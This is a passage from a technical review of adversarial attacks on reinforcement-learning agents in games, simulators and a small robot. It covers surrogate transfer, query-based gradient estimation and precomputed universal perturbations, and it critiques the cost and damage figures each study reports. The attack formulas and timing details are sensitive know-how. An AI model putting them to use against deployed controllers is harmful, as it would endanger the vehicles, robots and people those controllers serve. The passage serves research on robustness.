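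They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. A simple test would have been to compare both attacks on the surrogate. If momentum did much more damage there but no more on the target, overfitting would be the likely cause. If it did no more damage on the surrogate either, the problem would be how they ran the attack. The idea has support from work on classifiers, where Demontis and colleagues found that a surrogate with an irregular loss can trap an attack in a local optimum that fails against a simpler target. Zhao and colleagues found that PGD lowered the score about as much as FGSM, but so did random noise, so their results can't show whether the hypothesis is right.

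### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who perturbs fewer observations is harder to detect. Lin and colleagues chose when to attack using the gap between the target's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions, but an eavesdropper does not have those probabilities. The action predictor's probabilities are a poor replacement because the predictor was trained only on one policy's behavior and has never learned what happens after a bad action.

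Inkawhich and colleagues work around this problem under the SRA threat model by using two models. A version of the frame predictor that also takes an action as input predicts the next frame for every possible action, and the value predictor scores each frame. The attacker perturbs the observation only when the scores differ by more than a threshold. With six actions, this takes twelve forward passes before the attacker computes any gradient.

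Over 30,000 time steps, this rule did markedly more damage than perturbing at random moments, but less than timing the attack with a surrogate policy trained in the environment. Inkawhich and colleagues blame the gap on the value predictor's very noisy estimates.

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) also tried to learn when to attack, using a copy of the target's policy. Their targets were DQN, A2C and PPO agents in CartPole, where an agent earns one point per step up to a maximum of 500. The attacker records 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of the target's play, including rewards, which is ten, five or two episodes if each runs to the maximum length.

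The copying method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, first trains a Q-network on the recordings. Part of its loss penalises the network unless the recorded action's Q-value exceeds that of every other action by a set margin. The network then continues to learn by trial and error, which requires a replica of the environment. The training runs lasted 100,000 steps, at least 20 times as many as the attacker had recorded. The attack therefore requires much more than the small number of demonstrations an eavesdropper could record.

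A second DQN then learns when to perturb. It loses a point for each perturbation and, at the end of the episode, gains the difference between 500 and the target's return. At this stage, Behzadan and Hsu assume that each perturbation makes the target take the action with the lowest Q-value in the copy, instead of computing any perturbations.

In a separate test, they computed real FGSM perturbations on the copied policies, with a step of 0.01 in the raw units of CartPole's four inputs, and counted how many changed the original policy's action. The table gives both results. The return is 500 minus the average loss they report.

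| Target | Recorded steps | Return when every perturbation succeeds | Perturbations per episode | Actions changed by real FGSM, per 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 175 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 78 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 3 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 156 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 151 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 22 |
| PPO | 5,000 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 174 |
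| PPO | 2,500 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 113 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 22.4 | 7.3 | 75 |

The low returns do not show that the copies were good. In an episode that ended after nine steps with seven or eight perturbations, the attacker perturbed almost every step. CartPole has two actions, and the pole falls within about ten steps if the cart keeps taking the wrong one, so the attacker hardly needs to know when to perturb. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) report in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* that the white-box version of the attack left almost the same returns, between 9 and 12 points. When they allowed the white-box attacker at most five perturbations per episode, the targets differed much more: the DQN agent lost 462.5 points, the PPO agent 268.2 and the A2C agent 224. They did not test the copied policies under such a limit, which would have been a harder test.

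The last column is a better measure of transfer. With 5,000 recorded steps, real perturbations changed the target's action at about a third of all steps. With 1,000 steps (two episodes), they changed 15% of actions for PPO, 4% for A2C and under 1% for DQN. The two-episode copy is therefore nearly useless against the DQN agent, even though the assumed attack still cut the agent's return to 14.

These experiments don't show how far the return falls under the real perturbations. The counts come from episodes of 500 steps, the longest CartPole allows, so either the game never received the changed actions or the agent balanced the pole for the whole episode despite them.

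### Recorded demonstrations of safe robots

A more recent attack is designed to cause safety violations. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent earns rewards but must also keep a separate cost below a limit. A car might earn reward for progress and incur a cost of 1 for every time step it spends over the speed limit. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to raise this cost in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Their only information about the target is 20 recorded episodes of a safe policy.

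The attacker trains three models:

- a constraint model, which scores observations from −1 (typical of the safe recordings) to +1 (typical of the attacker's own agent, which is still learning);
- a surrogate policy, which is that same learning agent, frozen at the end of its training;
- a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each control step, the attacker feeds a perturbed observation to the surrogate policy, uses the dynamics model to predict the observation that the resulting action would lead to, and scores that prediction with the constraint model. PGD then adjusts the perturbation over 25 iterations to raise the score. The dynamics model receives the unperturbed observation because the attack changes what the robot perceives, not its actual position.

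The attack never queries the target, whereas *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) runs the target throughout the training of its attack on image-based agents. The attacker still needs an environment that matches the task, including its reward, to train the surrogate policy. This training takes only two rounds of 6,000 steps each, compared with up to 200 million steps for the Atari surrogates of 2017.

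Fan and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated car and drone, each following a circle (CarCircle and DroneCircle) or a straight corridor (CarRun and DroneRun), and on a map in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The attack raised the cost more than random perturbations of the same size in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and ε. In 7, it also beat attacks that used the target's own estimates of reward and cost.

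They also ran the same attack using the target's own network instead of the surrogate policy, to measure how much the attack loses in transfer. The figures below are mean costs per episode at ε = 0.10, where an episode has at most 300 steps and each step costs at most 1. ε bounds the change to raw sensor values, which are not scaled to 0–1. The surrogate figures are averages over 50 episodes, and the others are averages over 20.

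| Task | No attack | Random noise | Surrogate policy | Target's own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

The transferred attack is nearly as strong as the white-box attack on CarCircle, but on DroneRun it has only a quarter of the white-box attack's effect and does less damage than noise, which doesn't require building the three models. At ε = 0.20 the transferred attack raised the DroneRun cost to 256. The loss in transfer therefore varies widely even among four similar tasks attacked with the same method.

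Return would have been a poor measure of the damage here. On MetaDrive, the attack raised the mean cost from 0.01 to 11.93 at the largest bound, ε = 0.007, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On DroneRun, the return was higher at the largest ε than at the smallest (964 against 829), although the cost was about 30 times higher. Total cost can also understate the damage, because a drone incurs no more cost after its episode ends. On DroneCircle, the violations per step kept rising up to ε = 0.20, by which point 94% of episodes ended early.

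The attack can also be built from recordings of a different policy. Fan and colleagues tested this on 11 pairs of independently trained policies, at three values of ε each, by building the attack from one policy's recordings and using it on the other. The median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings. Attacks built from the other policy's recordings beat random noise in 25 of the 33 cases, while those built from the target's own did so in only 19. That 19 of 33 is noticeably weaker than the 12 of 15 in the main experiment, which had one target per task. Some of the failures came from CarRun, where violations are so rare that the constraint model sometimes learned nothing useful from the target's own recordings.

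The attack also worked on a small physical robot driving on an indoor track. At ε = 0.1, it drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of 300 steps. The robot stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random perturbations of the same size and in all 20 runs without an attack. With access to the target's network, the attack succeeded in all 5 runs. Two simpler attacks, which used the same surrogate policy but only tried to change its action as much as possible, drove the robot off the track in 10 of 25 runs. Predicting where an action leads therefore seems to help a perturbation transfer, at least on this robot.

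These were small samples from four sessions over two days, and the experimenters did not alternate between attacks within a session. They also altered the 130 numbers that the policy receives after another network has compressed the camera image. An attacker would have to break into the robot's software to do that, and holding a misleading picture in front of the camera would not help. Fan and colleagues have not tested the attack when the attacker's environment differs from the robot's real one, as it would for most outsiders.

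## Transfer compared with querying the target in a driving simulator

An attacker who can query the target may not need a surrogate, because they can estimate the target's gradient from its outputs. Querying is possible when a company ships an executable copy of its agent to customers or offers the agent as an online service. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019, revised 2022) compared gradient estimation through queries with two kinds of surrogate. The main target was a DQN agent in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Its nine actions combined steering left, right or straight ahead with accelerating, slowing down or neither.

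### Four ways to obtain a gradient

In plain transfer, the attacker trains another agent in the same simulator and computes FGSM perturbations on it, without querying the target.

The imitation attack also runs FGSM on a surrogate, but trains that surrogate on the target's outputs. The attacker collects observations together with the target's Q-values for every action, q_T, and adjusts the surrogate's own values, q_S, to minimise

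L = Σ softmax(q_T / τ) · ln[ softmax(q_T / τ) / softmax(q_S) ]

where the sum runs over all actions and all recorded observations. The loss is zero only when the surrogate's probabilities match the target's. It comes from policy distillation, a method for training one network to reproduce another. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss stresses the target's favourite action. If two actions have Q-values of 2.0 and 1.9, the softmax gives them probabilities of 52% and 48% at τ = 1, but 73% and 27% at τ = 0.1.

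This attacker gets nine numbers per observation, but the chosen action alone can be enough, as it was for Inkawhich and colleagues' eavesdropper. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), the attacker records traffic data from the road on which they approach a junction, along with the signal phases the controller chose, and trains a surrogate on those pairs offline. False queue reports computed on the surrogate also misled the real controller.

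The finite-difference attack has no surrogate. To estimate the gradient for input value i, the attacker raises that value by a small δ, lowers it by δ, and compares the two losses:

gᵢ = [ L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ) ] / 2δ

Here eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all others. Each value takes two queries, so an observation with d values takes 2d. The attacker then uses the estimated gradient to perturb the observation, as in FGSM.

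Xiao and colleagues define L by the action with the lowest Q-value, so the perturbation pushes the target towards the action it rates worst. Huang and colleagues' FGSM only pushes the target away from its preferred action. The finite-difference attack and transferred FGSM therefore differ in their goals as well as in their source of gradients, and the more ambitious goal may account for part of any difference in damage.

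The attacker also needs the target's Q-values, because changing one pixel slightly almost never alters the chosen action. Xiao and colleagues did not test two query attacks that Schott and colleagues list, the Boundary Attack and SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). The Boundary Attack needs only the chosen output. SPSA needs scores, but it shifts all the inputs at once in a random direction, so a rough gradient estimate takes two queries regardless of image size.

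Their own way to save queries relies on large gradients lying close together in an image. The sampled attack estimates the gradients of some random pixels and keeps the pixels whose gradient reaches a threshold θ. It then does the same for the neighbours of the pixels it kept, and repeats. They prove that this finds a higher share of large gradients than random sampling does, as long as the neighbours of large-gradient pixels are more likely than a random pixel to have large gradients. If 10% of all pixels have large gradients, for example, the method helps when more than 10% of those neighbours do.

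They also bound the total error of the estimate by S·C·δ² + (d − S)·θ, where S is the number of large-gradient pixels and C is a constant. The first term comes from using a finite δ and the second from ignoring small gradients. The bound assumes that the search has found every large gradient, but it may miss some if the attacker stops early to save queries.

### Queries converted to seconds

Xiao and colleagues count 84 × 84 × 2 = 14,112 queries for a full estimate on one frame. The sampled attack used about 1,230 to 6,090 queries, depending on how many times it moved on to neighbouring pixels.

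The full count of 14,112 queries is probably too low for an attacker who perturbs every input value separately. The TORCS network takes twelve stacked 84 × 84 images, or 84,672 values, so two queries per value would make 169,344. The lower count is right if the attacker changes each pixel in all twelve images together, or perturbs only one image.

The table shows how long each attack takes per frame and how much damage it does. The times assume that queries are sent one after another and take 1 millisecond each. The return is the total reward over the first 500 frames. In the transfer row, the surrogate is a different policy from the target.

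| Attack on TORCS | Queries per frame | Time per frame | Return, ε = 0.05 | Return, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| FGSM on the target's own network | white-box | – | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| FGSM on a separately trained surrogate | 0 | – | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Sampled differences, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 1.2 s | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Sampled differences, 20 rounds | about 2,030 | 2.0 s | 89.8 | 23.6 |
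| Sampled differences, 40 rounds | about 3,530 | 3.5 s | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 14.1 s | 11.9 | 14.9 |

If each query to a remote service took 50 milliseconds, a full estimate would take almost 12 minutes, and the sampled estimate with the fewest queries would take about a minute. If each query took 1 millisecond, the attacker would have time for 16 queries per frame at 60 frames a second.

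Attacking all 500 frames with full estimates takes about 7 million queries. The imitation attack needs at most one query for each observation it records, and none once the surrogate is trained. Seven million queries could therefore label more than the roughly 5.3 million observations that Inkawhich and colleagues' eavesdropper needed for each surrogate model.

### Which attack did the most damage

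On TORCS, the 2019 version ranks both the imitation attack and full finite differences above plain transfer. It tests each surrogate-based attack with two surrogates, one with the target's network design and one with a different design. The imitation attack beat plain transfer even when its surrogate had the different design and plain transfer's surrogate had the target's. Learning from the target's outputs seems to have mattered more than matching its architecture. But the two designs were similar, with identical convolutional layers and one extra 128-unit layer in the larger network, so the test provides little evidence about surrogates that differ a lot from the target.

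The 2019 version plots these results but does not tabulate them. The revision gives returns as numbers, but it drops the imitation attack and does not specify which network design the transfer surrogate used.

The gap between querying and transfer looks small in these results. At ε = 0.05, the transferred attack removed 92% of the return and full finite differences removed 98%. At ε = 0.10, both removed 97%. Xiao and colleagues reasonably call finite differences only slightly better here. The sampled attack needed about 3,500 queries per frame to match the transferred attack, which needed none. With the fewest queries, the sampled attack left 220.6 points of return at ε = 0.05, probably because it estimated gradients for only about 9% of the pixels in an 84 × 84 frame and left the rest unchanged.

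Random noise doesn't explain the damage on TORCS, though it might explain the damage in the Atari experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Adding a random pattern with the same bound to every TORCS frame after the first 10 or 60 left the return between 582 and 604, slightly above the return without an attack.

The ranking does not hold in the other four environments. The targets were DQN policies in Pong and the racing game Enduro, and DDPG policies for the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper.

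| Environment | ε | No attack | FGSM on the target's own network | FGSM on a surrogate | Full finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 or 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 |
| Enduro | 0.005 or 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 |

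Across the ten combinations of environment and bound, including TORCS, finite differences did more damage in five and transfer did more in the other five. Most of the gaps are too small to mean much, especially as the returns are reported without any measure of spread. In Pong, an agent that loses 14 points in 500 frames loses one about every 36 frames, so it may already be losing about as fast as the game allows. In Hopper, every attack left a return of about 1,700, and doubling the bound hardly changed it.

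By far the largest gap is in favour of transfer. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005, transferred perturbations left a return of 2,150, against 6,174 for finite differences. They also did more damage than FGSM on the target's own network, which left 3,448. This may be chance, as with the hardened image classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, and one pair of policies is too few to tell whether it would happen again.

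The returns are nominally for the first 500 frames, but the unattacked returns for the two robots match those for full episodes of 1,000 steps. In Enduro, an unattacked episode lasts 16,634 frames and earns 1,308 points, so 500 frames cover only 3% of it.

### "Too slow" or faster than FGSM

The 2019 version contradicts itself about speed. Its table of attacks marks full finite differences as too slow for real time, but its discussion recommends finite differences for training robust agents because they are faster than FGSM, which requires backpropagation.

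The query counts support the table. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so FGSM takes about as much as three forward passes. A full estimate takes 14,112 forward passes, about 4,700 times as much computation as FGSM, and even the sampled estimate with the fewest queries takes about 400 times as much. An attacker with a local copy could run thousands of queries in one batch on a graphics processor, which would cut the waiting time well below the table's figures, but could also run FGSM on the same processor. The revision keeps the "too slow" label and drops the claim that finite differences are faster. Finite differences can keep up with a running agent only if the attacker reuses one perturbation over many later frames.

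A full finite-difference estimate takes few queries when the observation is small. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020), which applies finite differences to a controller for electric delivery vehicles, describes the burden as insignificant because the state has few values. It recommends transfer for an attacker who has the training environment but can't query the target. HalfCheetah's standard observation has 17 values, so a full estimate takes 34 queries, or 34 milliseconds at the assumed rate. HalfCheetah needs the fewest queries of the tasks compared, but it is also where querying lost most clearly to transfer. Querying had a small advantage on TORCS, where it takes hundreds of times more queries.

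Slow computation also matters less if the attacker can finish it in advance. Xiao and colleagues used sampled finite differences to design a printed patch for an Anki Vector, a toy robot that a DQN agent steered around an enclosed playground. They optimised the patch over random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast, so that it would still work after being printed and placed imprecisely. The patch succeeded when it made the robot take the action they had chosen, which could lead to a collision. Placed directly in front of the robot, it succeeded at 50% of the viewing angles, against 55% for a white-box patch, which was computed with the target's weights. In four less favourable positions, the rates were 29% to 38% for the query-based patch and 33% to 48% for the white-box one. They reported no rates for a blank or random patch, so it is hard to tell how much of this success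 came from the design. They also did not test a patch computed on a surrogate, which would have shown whether the queries were worth making.

### Learning the attack from the target's feedback

Yu and Sun (2022) argue in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a failed surrogate attack does not show that the target is robust, because perturbations computed on a surrogate do not always transfer. The two papers they cite for this claim are about image classifiers, but their own Pong results, described below, support it for reinforcement learning.

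The alternative, advRL-GAN, trains a second reinforcement learning agent to attack the target. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. At each step, the attacking agent compresses the current screen into a list of features and adds a perturbation to that list. The generator turns the result back into a screen, the target acts on it, and the attacking agent receives the target's reward with the sign reversed. Over many episodes, the attacking agent becomes more likely to choose perturbations that led to low scores.

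The generator's training loss has four parts:

L_G = −D(s̃) + 10·L_adv + 0.1·L_latent + 10·L_norm

D(s̃) is the discriminator's score for the altered screen s̃, which is high when the screen looks real. L_adv is meant to steer the target towards its worst action, L_latent keeps the perturbed features close to a normal distribution, and L_norm is the L1 distance between the original and altered screens. The printed formula for L_adv uses the attacking agent's own output in place of the target's action probabilities, so it is unclear how this term influences the target without the target's gradient. L_adv still matters in practice, since the attack barely changed the Pong agent's score when trained without it.

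Training took 800,000 steps. Yu and Sun give no query count, but their algorithm queries the target twice per step, once on the original screen to find its worst action and once on the altered screen to get the action it takes. That makes about 1.6 million queries, or 27 minutes at 1 millisecond each, plus the time to run the game. Full finite differences would use the same number of queries on about 113 frames. After training, advRL-GAN needs no more queries and only runs its own networks on each screen. But the attacker must be able to run the target in the game throughout training and see its ranking of actions, which is more access than plain transfer requires.

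Yu and Sun compared advRL-GAN with six other attacks on A3C agents. They computed each attack both on the target's own network and on surrogates with a different architecture. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation that balances small size against a large effect, was often the strongest. The table gives the average return over ten trials.

| Game | No attack | Best attack from a surrogate | advRL-GAN | Best attack on the target's own network |
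|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 19.5 | −12.1 | −21.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,767 | 250 |

(The Pong column for white-box attacks also contains a return of −22, which the scoring of Pong does not allow, so the table leaves it out.)

Only the Pong result clearly favours advRL-GAN. In the other two games, its advantage over the best transferred attack is small compared with the apparent noise in the results. In Breakout, for example, the agent's return was 116.6 when transferred FGSM at ε = 0.0005 perturbed every frame, but 82.1 when it perturbed each frame with probability one half. Attacking less often should not normally do more damage, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

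Yu and Sun found that transfer failed almost completely in Pong, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that it did as much damage there as a white-box attack. The two studies' targets used different algorithms. Yu and Sun also limited their gradient attacks to ε of 0.003 or less, while Xiao and colleagues used 0.005 or more. Yu and Sun's result therefore shows that transfer can fail at tight bounds, but not that it would fail at the bounds used on TORCS.

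Measuring the size of changes by L1 distance also favours advRL-GAN. The L1 distance between its altered Pong screens and the originals was about 5% of that for the best transferred attack, but advRL-GAN had no limit on how far a single pixel could change, and it concentrated its changes around the paddle. The natural comparison would have been a transferred attack with an L1 limit, like those that transferred well for Huang and colleagues, but Yu and Sun did not include one.

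They also did not test a surrogate that imitates the target, although an attacker with 1.6 million queries could easily have trained one. The comparison is between an attacker who used the target's feedback throughout and one who never queried the target, so it can't show whether that feedback is more useful for training an attack directly or for improving a surrogate.

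## Attacks that must keep up with a 60 Hz game

The query-based attacks on TORCS are far too slow for a game running at 60 frames a second. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient directly, but must still deliver the perturbation before the next frame arrives. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) measures how much time the attacker has and how much of it several attacks use. It also presents attacks that do nearly all their computation before the game starts.

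Their attacker copies the target's weights exactly, so the experiments measure cost and white-box damage, not transfer between different policies.

### The time limit

The attacker has to fit into the time between two frames that the agent does not need for itself:

T_max = 1/(frame rate) − response time

At 60 Hz a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. The agent uses part of that time to run its network on the input and carry out the chosen action, and the attacker has the rest, T_max. The DQN agent playing Pong responds in about 0.4 ms, so T_max is 16.3 ms. The PPO and A2C agents take about 1 ms, so T_max is 15.7 ms. For two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, T_max is 7.9 ms. An attacker who needs longer has to pause or delay the game, which Tekgul and Marchal consider infeasible in practice.

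They also assume that the attacker can read the agent's memory but cannot write to it. This rules out FGSM, even though it takes only 1.3 ms per state, well within the time limit. FGSM perturbs the agent's whole state, a stack of four frames, and three of those frames are already in memory before it can compute anything. The attacker would have to rewrite them, and an attacker able to do that would not need adversarial perturbations, because they could replace the stored frames with anything they liked.

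### Computing one perturbation for every state

A universal perturbation avoids both problems, because the attacker has it ready before the first frame. Tekgul and Marchal adapted a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised for image classifiers. In the version called UAP-S, the attacker:

1. copies the target's Q-network (or, for PPO and A2C, the critic, which estimates how good a state is) and records every state of one episode;
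2. keeps the states where the choice of action matters most, which are those where the variance of the action probabilities is at least the episode's average;
3. starts with a perturbation r of zero and goes through these states in turn, and wherever adding r leaves the action unchanged, finds the smallest further change Δr that alters it;
4. adds Δr to r and clips every value to within ε;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 until r changes the action in 95% of the states, or until a set number of passes.

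Step 2 is a variation on the rule Lin and colleagues used to time their attacks. The variance is zero when the agent's scores for all actions are equal.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, another method from image classification. Let Q′ be the Q-value of some other action minus that of the current action, and let w′ be the gradient of Q′ with respect to the input. If Q′ is linear near the current state, the shortest step that makes the two actions equal is

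Δr = ( |Q′| / ‖w′‖₂² ) · w′

DeepFool takes this step towards the nearest alternative action and repeats until the choice changes. In the earlier linear example, with a preference of 0.12, the step lowers the first input by 0.111, raises the second by 0.067, and lowers the third and fourth by 0.044 and 0.089, which brings the preference to exactly zero. But with ε = 0.1, clipping limits the change to the first input to 0.1 and leaves a preference of about 0.006, so the policy still chooses the same action.

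UAP-S produces a separate pattern for each of the four frames in a state. The attacker can add each pattern as its frame arrives if each frame belongs to only one state. The agents meet this condition as Tekgul and Marchal describe them, because they build a new state at every fourth frame. Many Atari agents instead keep a sliding stack, in which a frame moves from the newest position to the oldest over several decisions. The frame would need a different pattern at each position, so UAP-S would have the same memory problem as FGSM.

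UAP-O avoids this by using one pattern for all four frames. It replaces the gradient in DeepFool's step with its average over the frames. The averaged step closes the whole gap between the actions only if the four gradients are identical. If they are equally large but at right angles, it closes only a quarter of the gap. This may be why UAP-O took nearly four times as long to compute as UAP-S for the DQN agent in Pong.

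The other universal attack, OSFW, comes from Xiao and colleagues. It is FGSM with the gradient averaged over the first k states of an episode:

r = ε · sign( (1/k) Σ ∇ₛ J(θ, sᵢ, aᵢ) )

where aᵢ is the action the agent chose in state sᵢ. The attacker adds r to every later state in that episode and starts again in the next one. Tekgul and Marchal's variant, OSFW(U), averages the gradients over k states from a previously recorded episode instead, and uses the result in all later episodes.

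### Damage in Atari

The table shows computation times for attacks on the DQN agent in Pong, and average returns over ten episodes for DQN agents in Pong and Freeway at ε = 0.01. All the perturbations come from the target's own weights or an exact copy of them.

| Attack | Offline cost | Online cost | Pong return | Freeway return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms per state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
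| OSFW | none | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |

At this bound every attack removes nearly all of the score, so it is hard to tell from the returns which attack is strongest. The differences are clearer at smaller bounds. Tekgul and Marchal tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Freeway and Breakout with ε from 0 to 0.01. FGSM generally did the most damage, as expected of an attack that tailors its perturbation to each state. UAP-S came second in almost every combination of agent and game, and it removed more than half the return in all nine from ε = 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. UAP-O was effective from about ε = 0.006.

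The exception at ε = 0.01 was the PPO agent in Freeway, which the attacks did not fully defeat. OSFW(U), for example, changed as few as 20–30% of the agent's actions in some episodes, and the agent's average return stayed high.

Random noise within the same bounds caused no significant drop, but Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent failed under noise of roughly 0.01 per pixel. Kos and Song found that an A3C agent in Pong withstood random noise up to 0.02 but did badly at 0.05 and above. Agents trained on the same game evidently differ in how well they tolerate noise.

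Tekgul and Marchal added their perturbations after the agent's software had converted each frame to greyscale and shrunk it to 84 × 84 pixels. An attacker who controls only the screen or the camera would have to find a perturbation that still works after those steps.

OSFW and OSFW(U) benefit from how repetitive Atari games are. Consecutive frames look alike and one episode resembles the next, so an average over a few states represents the others well. To test OSFW(U) without this similarity, Tekgul and Marchal used it against an image classifier on ImageNet photographs. OSFW(U) changed the classifier's label for at most 30% of the images, compared with 78% for the original UAP method at the same bound. They infer that UAP-S would also beat OSFW(U) against agents in less predictable environments. This is plausible, but unrelated photographs are a much harder case than a camera feed, in which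 successive frames still resemble each other.

### Damage on the simulated robots

For Walker2d and Humanoid, the targets were PPO agents, and each return was averaged over 50 episodes. A robot's state holds a single observation, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack here.

| Target | FGSM, per state | OSFW, per episode | UAP-S, offline | Precomputed attacks, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.31 ms | 20 ms | 8.75 s | 0.029 ms |
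| Humanoid | 0.35 ms | 20 ms | 35.9 s | 0.024 ms |

FGSM did the most damage on Humanoid, but on Walker2d, UAP-S did more damage than FGSM at bounds (ε) of 0.12 and above. The attacks needed a bound of about 0.2, the largest tested, to fool the robots effectively. That is about 20 times the bound used against the Atari agents, but the two are not directly comparable because one limits changes to joint angles and speeds and the other limits changes to pixel brightness.

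The attack's objective may explain much of the difficulty. A robot's actions are continuous, so the attacker has no list of Q-values to reorder. Tekgul and Marchal instead lowered the critic's estimate of the state's value. But the critic does not choose the action, so its estimate can fall without changing what the policy does. They suggest also copying the policy network and maximising the change in its action probabilities, but leave this to future work.

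### When computing in advance saves work

FGSM spends 1.3 ms on every state, while UAP-S spends 36.4 seconds once and then 0.027 ms per state. The total computation is equal after n states, where

n = 36.4 s / (1.3 ms − 0.027 ms) ≈ 28,600

The Pong agent works through 15 states a second, so the attacker would have to keep attacking for about 32 minutes before UAP-S saved any computation. UAP-O would need about 108,600 states, or two hours. The same calculation for the other targets gives:

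| Target | States before UAP-S saves work | States before OSFW(U) saves work |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 28,600 | 4,200 |
| Pong, PPO | 20,200 | 3,400 |
| Pong, A2C | 5,500 | 3,500 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 31,100 | about 70 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 110,000 | about 60 |

These figures are rough. The offline time for UAP-S against the DQN agent has a standard deviation of 21.1 seconds, and that variation alone could put the break-even point anywhere between 12,000 and 45,000 states. The reported UAP-O times for DQN and PPO are identical, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.

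The OSFW(U) figures for Pong look too high. Averaging k gradients should take about as long as running FGSM on k states, so OSFW(U) should break even after slightly more than k states. The robot figures are consistent with a k of about 60. In Pong, 5.3 seconds would be enough to compute about 4,100 gradients, which seems far more than the attack needs. The time may include other work, such as playing the frames or moving data. If so, the true break-even point comes much earlier.

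Break-even points matter little to most attackers, since 36 seconds of computing costs almost nothing. In practice, precomputing helps by shortening the delay and removing the need to rewrite frames in memory. Both FGSM and UAP-S finish in time in Pong. A controller that acts 1,000 times a second would leave the attacker less than 1 ms, and at these speeds only the precomputed perturbation would fit.

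The memory advantage depends on the agent. Tekgul and Marchal say that FGSM needs write access to memory on the robots too. But a robot's state contains no older observations, so an attacker without that access could intercept each sensor reading, perturb it and pass it on a third of a millisecond later.

Missing the time limit also matters less for OSFW than for an attack that computes a new perturbation for every state. The computation takes 5.3 seconds, during which the DQN agent plays about 80 states undisturbed. After that, the attacker only has to add the finished perturbation to each state, so the attack can run in real time. On the robots, the delay is about three time steps. Starting late in every episode does reduce the damage.

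### Universal perturbations and separately trained policies

A transfer attacker would first have to obtain a surrogate. Training one took Huang and colleagues up to two days, which makes the 36 seconds for UAP-S negligible. The break-even point against FGSM stays the same, because both attacks would need the surrogate. Tekgul and Marchal did not measure how much damage a universal perturbation does to a separately trained policy, either in their main experiments or in the appendices. They planned to copy the target through its outputs and then look for universal perturbations that transfer.

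*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) offers indirect evidence about transfer between policies. It uses universal perturbations to identify stolen policies. The owner computes perturbations that mislead their own policy and any copy of it, but not independently trained policies. If a suspect agent picks the same actions as the owner's policy on perturbed states, it is probably a copy. The experiments cover DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, with ε = 0.05.

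A thief might disguise a stolen policy by training it a little further. Tekgul and Asokan did this for 200 episodes at a hundredth of the original learning rate, and compared their own perturbations with UAP. The table shows how often the retrained Pong agent took the same wrong action as the original, counting only states where both agents chose the same action without the perturbation and the perturbation changed the original agent's action.

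| Pong agent | UAP | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 94% |
| DQN | 12% | 92% |
| PPO | 40% | 98% |

The UAP perturbation for the DQN agent thus lost most of this effect on a policy that had nearly the same weights and played just as well. Tekgul and Asokan attribute this to UAP searching for the smallest change that works, which leaves the perturbed state barely past the point where the agent switches actions. A slight change in the weights can move that point. Their own perturbations instead change every pixel by the full ε.

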